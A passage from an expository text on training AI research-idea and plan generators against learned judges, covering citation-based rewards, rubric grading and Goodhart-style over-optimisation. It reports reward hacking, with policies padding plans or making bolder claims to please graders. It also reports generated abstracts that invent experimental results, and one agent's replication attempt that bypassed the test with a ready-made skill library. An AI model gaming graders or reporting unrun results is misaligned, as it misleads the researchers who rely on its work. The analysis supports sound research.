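Citations offer far more data than reviews. Tong and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback because they treat a citation count as a scientific community's verdict on a paper. They built 720,341 pairs from a pool of 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024. The two papers in each pair come from the same subfield and roughly the same date, which avoids the most obvious unfair comparisons, such as a new mathematics paper against an old one about language models.

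The papers in a pair must also differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count, so that there is a clear winner. Papers with 100 and 80 citations don't qualify, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs and computer science for about 10%.

Tong and colleagues used these pairs to train Scientific Judge, a model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best version, with 30 billion parameters, got 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. On 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, it got 83.1% right.

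These are good results on a strict test. An answer counts only if the model picks the correct paper whichever is shown first, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. However, the main test pairs were easier than the training pairs, as their citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without training on these pairs, so a strong general model already has most of the ability that this training could teach.

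Tong and colleagues trained the idea generator with a four-billion-parameter version of the judge instead of the 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge scored 77.3% on the main test and 80.9% on the 2025 papers.

### Rewarding an idea by its win rate

The idea generator is called Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up, also in the form of a title and abstract. The judge can compare two proposals but doesn't give either one a mark. Tong and colleagues therefore have the policy write a group of $G$ ideas for the same paper, compare every idea with every other, and use each idea's win rate as its reward:

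$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of ideas in the group that idea } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

They used groups of eight, which take 28 comparisons. A group of four takes six. Suppose idea A beats B, C and D, idea B beats C and D, and idea C beats D. The win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, and GRPO turns them into these advantages:

| Idea | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
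| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The judge might also be inconsistent. If A still beats everything, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, then A has a win rate of 1 and the others have 0.33 each. The advantages are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the rest.

The mean win rate is 0.5 in both cases, and it always will be. Every comparison produces exactly one win, so a group of $G$ ideas shares $G(G-1)/2$ wins between them, however good or bad they are. The mean reward is

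$$\frac{1}{G} \times \frac{1}{G-1} \times \frac{G(G-1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

In most reinforcement learning, developers watch the average reward to see whether training is working. That doesn't work here, because the average stays at 0.5 throughout training whether the ideas improve or turn into gibberish.

The spread of the rewards also can't show whether the ideas have improved. Whenever the judge ranks four ideas consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether the ideas are nearly identical or very different. A change in the spread can show that the judge has become more or less consistent.

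Win rates have an advantage over individual scores. If every idea in a group makes the same inflated claim, none of them gains an edge from it, whereas a reward model that scored them one at a time might overrate them all. This protection fails when one abstract makes a bolder claim than the others and wins because of it, since training then favours boldness.

To measure any change during training, developers need to compare new ideas with a fixed set, such as ideas from the starting model. If the judge used in training also makes these comparisons, the win rate is a proxy score and could keep rising after the ideas have stopped improving. To notice that, developers would need a separate measure of quality that training doesn't use.

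Tong and colleagues also penalised the policy only lightly for diverging from the reference model. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, although we can't infer from the weight alone how far the policy moved.

### Who judged the ideas

Tong and colleagues compared each trained model's ideas with those of its starting model. The 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time, and the four-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. Both did about as well on follow-ups to papers from later in 2025.

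Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged these ideas by majority vote, with no human judges. Using different models from the small judge that gave the reward is a sensible precaution, because all three are less likely to share a quirk of that judge. They also predict citations fairly well, and their majority vote was right on 84.4% of the real paper pairs.

But the three models were given the same instructions as the judge in training and asked the same question about which of two papers would have more citations if both came out at the same time. The result shows that Scientific Thinker learned to write abstracts that language models expect people to cite, but it can't show that the ideas are good, or even that people would cite them. The accuracy of 84.4% was measured on real papers with known citation counts, and ideas that exist only as abstracts have no such counts.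 Relying on the judge for these abstracts assumes that it generalises from human papers to machine-written ones, which CycleReviewer failed to do.

A second comparison suggests that citation data contributed less than the headline figures imply. Tong and colleagues also trained the larger model using an ordinary four-billion-parameter model that had never trained on citations as the judge. The trained model's ideas beat the starting model's 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations clearly helped, raising this to 81.5%, but most of the gain occurred without it.

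After training, the larger model's ideas won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3%. It won most comparisons with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost most of those with Gemini 3 Pro. This is impressive for a small open model, but the three competitors were also the three judges.

Many of the abstracts also contain invented findings. In one example, the starting paper argues that a common way of training models to reason mostly amplifies what they already know. Scientific Thinker proposes rewarding a model for exploring unlikely paths when it is uncertain. Its abstract then claims that the method recovered more correct answers in mathematics, programming and science, although nobody had run it. The starting model's abstract makes similar claims about its own idea, so the training didn't cause this problem, but it did nothing to discourage it.

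*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a language model judging only the text often can't distinguish an idea that researchers have carried out from one that nobody has tested. A judge that reads only an abstract is likely to have the same problem. Such a judge can also penalise honesty. In the paper's pilot study, the judge treated a citation of earlier work as a sign that the idea was unoriginal, so a proposal could have done better by leaving the citation out.

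### Citations as a measure of quality

Even perfect predictions of citation counts would be worth training on only if citations track quality. The best argument that they do is that citations come from many people over a long time. A conference paper may have three or four reviewers, who read it once. A researcher who cites a paper has usually found some use for it, so a paper with 200 citations has usually been useful to far more people than any review panel could include.

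Scientific Judge also does well on measures it never trained on. Tong and colleagues tested it on 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, where the correct answer was the paper with the better review scores. The small judge's accuracy was 79.4%, up from 65.3% before its citation training. So the qualities that earn papers citations overlap with those that reviewers like. The overlap may be weaker than the 79.4% accuracy suggests, because the pairs matched papers from the top tenth of each year's scores with papers from the bottom tenth.

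To test whether the judge had merely learned to recognise famous laboratories, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. In another 245 pairs, both papers were about closely related topics. Citation training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so fame and fashionable topics are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

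Judges trained to predict review scores or citation counts probably rely partly on institutional reputation. In one published example, the larger judge compares a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with a paper about a tool for extracting structured information from text. It picks the Gemini report, giving "Institutional and Brand Influence" as one reason. The prediction was reasonable and correct, but it is almost worthless as a guide to which project was better science.

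The judge also transfers well to Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news, social media, blogs and policy documents. The small version got 82.6% of those pairs right, slightly more than on the review scores. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that the judge has learned something general about what scientists value. But they also say Altmetric measures attention, not scientific quality. A judge that had mostly learned to predict attention would do well on citations, on Altmetric and, to some extent, on review scores.

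Like expert ratings, citation counts contain error, and some of it is systematic. People cite some papers to refute them, and they cite surveys, datasets and well-known models out of convenience. A sound study of a rare disease may get 15 citations because only 15 groups work on it, and matching papers by subfield corrects for this only if the subfields are narrow enough. A null result may get hardly any citations even if it saves other laboratories a year of wasted work.

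Another problem is that citations take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its total expected citations over an unlimited future, but for the 2025 papers they used counts from July 2026. A paper from December 2025 therefore had about seven months to collect citations. Early counts favour work that others can use quickly, and Tong and colleagues note that some important papers are cited slowly at first.

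This matters more for training an idea generator than for ranking finished papers. Among finished papers, broad appeal often goes along with substance, since it is hard to get hundreds of researchers to use a method that doesn't work. An idea generator can produce ideas that have the appeal without the substance. Starting from a paper on financial reasoning in language models, the untrained model proposed teaching such models to notice when data are missing and ask for them. Scientific Thinker proposed "MarketFlow", which would keep adjusting a model to live market data. All three judges preferred MarketFlow, partly for its broad applicability and its fit with current trends. MarketFlow may get more citations, but the untrained model's idea would be easier to test, and a researcher with one graduate student and six months might well choose it.

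## Training on written grading criteria

Some groups reward agents for satisfying a written rubric. If the rubric requires a control experiment, a plan without one loses marks, even if its topic is fashionable. A judge that predicts citations doesn't have to check for anything in particular, so an idea like MarketFlow can win on its appeal alone. Rubrics only work if someone writes good criteria for each task and the grader can recognise when a plan meets them.

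### Turning papers into goals and rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) extracts rubrics from published papers rather than asking experts to write thousands of them. A finished paper already records the problem its authors faced, their constraints and much of what they learned. The team used this material to train a model that takes a research goal and writes a plan, proposing a method and experiments but not carrying them out.

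The language model Llama 4 Maverick reads each paper and picks out up to three ideas that seem new. For each idea, it describes the problem as it stood before the researchers had it, and this description becomes the research goal. It also writes a reference solution that summarises what the researchers did, and 15 criteria for a good plan. The criteria can't concern the results, since nobody writing a plan could know them. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best goal from each paper.

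The resulting dataset, ResearchPlanGen, has 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR. It also has goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects, including physics and economics.

In one example, the goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools more reliably. Some of its ten criteria restate the goal, such as the requirement that the method be fully automated. Others cover things the planner has to think of, such as trying each tool in many different situations.

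Some criteria follow the original paper too closely. One of the ten requires the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. This is sensible, but the method could instead stop when language models no longer make mistakes with the tool, and a plan that proposed this might lose the mark. Goel and colleagues tell the grader to accept valid alternatives to the reference solution, but this doesn't help much when the criterion itself requires one team's solution. Even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly can therefore mark down good plans.

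Most of the criteria seem better than that. Experts later rated their importance at an average of 4.3 on a five-point scale, and 84% of the criteria scored at least 4, meaning a good plan would probably have to satisfy them.

### How the grader scores a plan

The policy starts as Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the grader is a frozen copy of the same model. The grader has an advantage because it sees the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy sees only the goal. It is also easier to check whether a plan includes a particular control than to think of the control. Goel and colleagues also point out that a developer training the best model in the world has no stronger model to use as a grader.

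The copy was too lenient at first, so the team told it to list a plan's weaknesses before giving any marks. It then takes each criterion in turn and checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

1. It covers everything the criterion asks for.
2. It is detailed and specific.
3. It has no important flaws that the plan overlooks.
4. It gives a good justification for the approach.
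5. It doesn't cost more money or effort than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation of any of the seven guidelines. If a plan had an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it would satisfy a given criterion only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the time.

The reward is the share of criteria satisfied, minus a penalty for breaking the format:

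$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{format violation}\}$$

The last term equals 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it begins and ends, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies four of ten criteria gets 0.4 if it keeps to the limit and −0.6 if it doesn't. A plan that satisfies all ten but is too long gets 0, the same as a short plan that satisfies none.

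Goel and colleagues added the 750-word limit because plans grew much longer in their early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to mention what the hidden rubric requires, and language models tend to favour long answers anyway. The limit applies only to the finished plan, so the policy can reason at any length beforehand. It can still crowd extra steps into the plan to try to satisfy more criteria.

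The team trained the policy with GRPO in groups of eight plans, with no KL penalty. They also tried training a four-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference solutions, but the share of criteria it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, as scored by Claude 4 Sonnet. The model picked up the style of the solutions, even their usual first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. Imitation worked better for CycleResearcher, which was trained on complete papers, whereas these reference solutions were vague summaries by another language model.

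### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 test goals, three experts compared a plan from the original model with one from the trained model. They had 45 minutes for each assessment, or 225 hours in all. In a pilot, the team had caught an annotator using a language model, so they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

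| Criterion | What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Usefulness to an average graduate student carrying out the project | 70.0% |
| Requirements | How well the plan meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Soundness | How thoroughly the plan tests its hypotheses and rules out alternatives | 72.5% |
| Predicted outcomes | Which plan would lead to better results if followed exactly | 73.4% |
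| Clarity | How clear it is what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | Which plan has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out. Experts still rated them modestly better overall, with the average score rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. In the ICML 2026 version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok-4-Thinking for 59.6% of goals.

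The experts' comparisons are stronger evidence than the language-model verdicts on Scientific Thinker's ideas, because the experts took no part in the training and compared the plans before seeing the rubrics. They could still be wrong about which plan was better, since nobody carried out either one. The 73.4% for predicted outcomes measures only what the experts expected to happen.

The experts also seem to have disagreed a lot about which plan was better for individual goals. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, we would expect all three to prefer it for $0.7^3 = 34\%$ of goals and the original model's for $0.3^3 = 3\%$, which is close to what happened. Tied scores may account for some of the disagreement. Still, the study is much better evidence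 about the average quality of the plans than about which plan was better for any one goal.

### How well AI judges agreed with the experts

Expert time was expensive, so Goel and colleagues used it only once, on machine learning, after they had finished developing the model. They relied on three AI judges (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) for medicine and the preprints. Training raised the plans' average rubric scores from these judges by 12% to 22% relative to the original model. A version trained only on medical papers also scored 15% higher than the original on machine-learning goals, which suggests that it had learned something general about planning.

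How much these results mean depends on whether the judges agree with experts. On the 100 goals that experts assessed, the majority vote of the three judges matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time. This sounds respectable, but a judge that always chose the trained model would have matched them about as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

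Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. The jury's kappa was 0.297, which implies that chance would have produced about 56% agreement and that the jury's agreement was about 30% of the way from that rate to 100%.

Individual judges varied widely in how well they agreed with the experts. GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of 0.441 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.269. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts exactly half the time, and its kappa of 0.076 is hardly better than chance. The experts were so divided that even an excellent judge couldn't match their majority very closely, but Claude's agreement was low even allowing for that.

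The AI judges were also much stricter than the experts. Experts judged that the original model's plans met 73.8% of the criteria, while the AI judges' figures for that model on the full set of machine-learning goals ranged from 18% to 36%. Part of this gap arose because experts often accepted imperfect answers despite instructions to be strict. For the tool-documentation goal, the original model wrote that its method needed no human annotation, but the method relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5-Thinking failed the plan on automation because of this contradiction, while Claude passed it.

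A rubric score can also conflict with the same judge's overall preference. The rubric scores Claude gave to medical plans rose from 38.8% to 43.5% after training, but when it compared whole plans side by side, it preferred the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time. For the preprints, Claude's rubric scores also rose, yet it preferred the trained model's plan in only 29.3% of comparisons. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model in both fields, and they agreed with the experts on machine learning more than Claude did, so Claude may have been wrong. But a plausible reason for the conflict is that adding a step to satisfy one more criterion raises a plan's rubric score even when it makes the plan as a whole worse.

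### When the grader's score stopped being informative

During training, Goel and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet score plans for a separate set of goals using the same rubrics. Claude's scores were not part of the reward, so they could serve as a held-out measure. The training grader's score rose throughout. Claude's score rose with it at first, then began to diverge at about step 120. This is over-optimisation, and the team used the model from step 100 for their main results.

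Because the two graders list every guideline violation, Goel and colleagues could see where the graders disagreed. Plans became more specific during training, and both graders rewarded this at first. After about step 140, only the training grader recorded any further improvement. The team read some of the later plans and found more superfluous detail, which may have been inflating the training grader's scores.

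As training went on, the training grader rated plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude, the held-out grader, rated them as less efficient. The votes support Claude's ratings, since the experts preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36.4% of the time. The experts judged feasibility by whether a plan had unnecessary steps or needless complexity, which is nearly the same as the grader's guideline on cost. The training grader was wrong, and Claude's ratings had indicated this before any expert saw a plan.

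Stopping training at step 100 did not keep the plans from becoming too complicated. The experts judged plans from that step, so the problem arose before the total scores diverged. The team chose the stopping point by Claude's total score, in which a higher score for thoroughness can offset a lower one for cost. Goel and colleagues suggest that researchers can remove unnecessary steps from a plan themselves, but an inexperienced graduate student may not know which steps those are.

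The evidence that overall quality started to fall at step 120 is weaker. The curves show the scores of two AI graders diverging, and Claude, the grader standing in for human judgement, agreed with experts on overall preference only slightly more than expected by chance. Its agreement was somewhat better on feasibility and clarity, with kappas of 0.203 and 0.220, than on requirements, soundness or predicted outcomes, where kappa was close to zero or negative. Its warning about cost therefore deserves more trust than its total score. Experts would need to compare plans from step 100 with plans from, say, step 200 to establish whether the later ones were worse.

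### Removing the KL penalty

Goel and colleagues tested a KL penalty on a four-billion-parameter policy, using the 30-billion-parameter model as the grader. After 200 steps, the policy satisfied 23.3% of criteria with the penalty and 29.7% without it, as scored by Claude. The starting model satisfied 12.0%.

Developers use the penalty to limit exploitation of the grader, but here it seems mainly to have held back useful changes, such as the move from vague plans to specific ones. It also didn't stop the plans from getting worse, as Claude's scores for specificity fell during training with the penalty but not without it.

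Goel and colleagues read samples from the policy trained without the penalty and found more specific details, fewer unsupported claims and no obvious exploitation of the grader. But no experts compared the two versions, and the result comes from one small policy trained for 200 steps. The scores of the 30-billion-parameter policy, which also trained without a penalty, diverged at about step 120. Removing the penalty therefore makes it more important to have a separate measure that shows when to stop training.

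Two other changes lowered the small policy's score by more. Removing the goal-specific criteria, which left only the general guidelines, lowered it to 20.9% of criteria satisfied. Removing the guidelines, so that the grader checked only whether a plan addressed each criterion, lowered it to 19.8%. Presumably a plan can address a criterion by briefly mentioning a control, and only the guidelines require it to explain how the control would work.

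### Checklist feedback on ideas

A rubric score shows how many criteria a draft failed, but not how to fix it. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains on written corrections as well as scores. The policy, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reads a research question with a short literature review and drafts a proposal. A judge then checks the draft against nine items. For each failed item, it quotes the faulty passage, explains the problem and suggests an edit. The policy uses these comments to revise the draft. Training rewards the drafts and the revisions together.

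All the proposals share the same checklist. Five items have priority: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks, and a method that could test the claim. The other four are innovation, writing, layout and length. If a proposal satisfies $P$ of the priority items and $S$ of the others, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \geq 4 \\ P + S & \text{if } P < 4 \end{cases}$$

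The formula is meant to give no extra reward for good formatting once a proposal meets nearly all the priority items. As published, though, it can reduce the reward when a proposal improves. A proposal that meets three priority items and all four others gets 7. If the policy adds a good section on risks, which is a fourth priority item, the reward falls to 4. Even a proposal that meets every item gets only 5. If the training used exactly this formula, it sometimes discouraged the improvements it was supposed to encourage, even if the judge was accurate.

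The results still improved. A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored proposals for 96 test questions on the same checklist. Nearly every proposal passed on layout, so *EvoIdeator* reports only the other eight items. The reported rates add up to an average of 2.45 items satisfied by the untrained model's first drafts and 3.10 by the trained model's. After one round of feedback, these averages rose to 4.34 and 4.81. Feedback alone therefore helped much more than training alone, but training still added to the gain from feedback.

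*EvoIdeator* presents its trained model as outperforming much larger ones on key criteria, and after revision the model did score highest for grounding, problem, risk and writing. Across all eight items, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 5.05 and DeepSeek-V3.2 4.92, both slightly more than the trained model, though it is impressive that such a small model came close.

The trained model was weak on feasibility here too. Its revised proposals passed on that criterion 31% of the time, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 53% for Gemini 3 Flash. The share of proposals that kept to the length limits fell from 37% to 18% after revision. This scheme deducts at most one point for exceeding the limits, and nothing once a proposal has four priority items, whereas Goel and colleagues' penalty cancels the whole reward.

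A language model assigned all these scores using the checklist that the policy had trained on, and a proposal can look feasible on this checklist without being feasible in a laboratory.

### Grading replications

A grader that sees only a plan can't tell whether the experiments would work. Falck and colleagues apply rubrics to experiments that an agent has run. Their dataset, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce the result. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

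Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim and not details like the range of an axis. The judge, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, has ten minutes to inspect the research agent's code and work log, compare the result with the original figure and rerun anything that looks doubtful. The reward is the average of five scores between 0 and 1, which cover the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the experiment it describes, use of the available computing, and honesty. A judge like this has a good chance of catching made-up results such as CycleResearcher's, because it can look for the code that should have produced them.

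The team trained Faraday, an agent that directs a larger coding agent and is based on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. In the last stages of training, they averaged three judgements of each attempt to reduce noise. They also had the judge divide credit among the agent's turns, which helps with the problem of giving one verdict to a long chain of actions. When they switched late in training to giving every turn equal credit, performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

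Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from scientific papers it had not trained on. These scores came from the same judge that provided the reward. Falck and colleagues report no separate grader to compare the judge with during training, so a divergence like the one at step 120 could have gone unnoticed.

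One of the tasks comes from a paper on whether an agent can use skills it learned by exploring a game to solve new problems. Faraday ran a learning phase and then tested the skills learned in it. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test problems, so it didn't test learning. An expert would surely prefer Faraday's attempt, but Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where the judge gave Faraday its largest leads.

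Two studies compared the judge with people. In the first, 19 researchers produced 76 rankings, each ordering six attempts at the same task. Kendall's tau measured agreement, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The judge and the researchers agreed at 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the same order. Two researchers agreed at 0.30, or 65% of pairs, while two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66, or 83%. The judge was far more consistent than the people it was meant to imitate, but that doesn't make its rankings correct.

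A simpler judge, which used the same instructions for every task, agreed with the researchers almost as well, at 0.15. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, the researchers sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). The team chose tasks on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Still, these results only weakly support the claim that the rubric judge captures researchers' taste. The rubric's clearer benefit is lower noise, since averaging three runs of the rubric judge was about as reliable as averaging eight runs of the simpler one.

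The second study compared Faraday with its rivals. Eleven researchers produced 41 rankings of three attempts each, without knowing which agent had made which attempt. They put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. However, the study included only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. This shows that researchers usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead. On a random sample of tasks, where the leads would usually be much smaller, Faraday would probably come first less often.

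## Why further optimisation lowers quality

After about step 120 of Goel and colleagues' training run, the training grader's score kept rising while a separate grader's score no longer kept pace. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, 2018). The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from the 1990s. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

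Optimising against a grader can go wrong in two main ways. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs favours those the grader happened to overrate, so the work turns out worse than its score indicates. Training can also push the policy towards outputs unlike any in the grader's training data, where a higher score may mean worse work.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a research agent writes many plans, and that a plan's quality is 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. Whatever the quality, the grader's score is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. The grader is therefore right on average. The nine combinations of quality and error are equally likely, and sorting them by score gives:

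| Score | Possible qualities | Average quality | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 7 or 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 7, 6 or 5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 or 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

A plan can only get an 8 if it is very good and the grader also overrates it. A developer who picks the top-scoring plans will always find them worse than their scores suggest, even though the grader is unbiased. Picking them is still right, because average quality rises with the score.

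Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. If quality and grader error are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the errors average zero, then the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(q \mid s) = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

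Here $\mu$ is the average quality, $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the grader's error. If $\mu = 5$ and both standard deviations are 1, a plan that scores 8 has an expected quality of 6.5. With a noisier grader, for which $\sigma_\varepsilon = 2$, a plan with the same score has an expected quality of only 5.6.

In best-of-n selection, the gap between score and quality grows with n. With both standard deviations at 1, the best-scoring of 16 plans has an average score of 7.5 and an average quality of about 6.2. For the best-scoring of 100, the averages are 8.5 and about 6.8. The gap grows from 1.3 to nearly 1.8, but quality also improves, and under these assumptions it always improves as n increases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a developer who knows how noisy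 the grader is can discount its scores.

All this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

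Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the grader give it a score of 100, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 16 plans will rarely contain the phrase, and its average quality is still about 6.2. With 100 plans, the average quality of the highest-scoring one is 6.6. With 1,000, it falls to 5.8, because the highest-scoring plan contains the phrase 63% of the time. With 10,000, that plan almost always contains the phrase, and its average quality is 5, the same as that of a plan picked at random.

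Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results of this kind for best-of-n-style selection and for reinforcement learning. If large errors are common enough, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with no gain in quality. If large errors are rare and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. They then tested two open reward models to see which case applies. The scores of 16,000 ordinary chatbot answers roughly followed a normal distribution, and a deliberate search for inputs with extremely high scores found none. These findings suggest that extreme scores are rare, but Kwa and colleagues also say that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

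If the score's errors are independent of quality, selecting on the score can at worst bring quality back down to the average of unselected work. Optimisation can make the work worse than that only if the changes that raise the score themselves lower quality.

### Outputs unlike the training data

Suppose a grader has learned from human research plans with zero to four control experiments each. Controls improve a plan at first, but each one takes money and time, so past a certain number, adding more makes the plan worse. In this example, the true quality of a plan with $c$ controls is $4 + c - 0.1c^2$. The grader scores plans using the straight line that best fits its training data, $4.2 + 0.6c$.

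| Controls | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The grader is never wrong by more than 0.2 on plans like those it learned from, and any test on human plans would show it to be excellent. But each extra control adds 0.6 to the score, so training keeps increasing the number of controls. A plan with nine controls is no better than a plan with one, yet it scores twice as high.

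Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. The error isn't random, so averaging several runs of the grader wouldn't help. More ratings of plans with zero to four controls would help only slightly, because quality rises almost linearly in that range, but a few ratings of plans with nine controls would reveal the error immediately. The change can also be sudden. Quality and score rise together up to five controls, so a developer who has seen this for most of a training run has good reason to trust the grader.

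A related problem, causal Goodhart, arises when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. One example is a large results table, which CycleResearcher could make up without doing careful work.

### How quality rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality falls. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of ratings, so the team replaced them with the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests, marking the answer that this "gold" model scored higher as the better one. They then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer had the higher gold score.

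They then optimised a policy against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model, which was much larger. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that the size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture.

The small model's score, the proxy score, kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell, and two simple curves describe it well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gain in gold score is

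$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the grader's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL).

To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. This gives

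$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, and setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Here the gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. (The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.)

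With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak for best-of-n is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4. The divergence is given by $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
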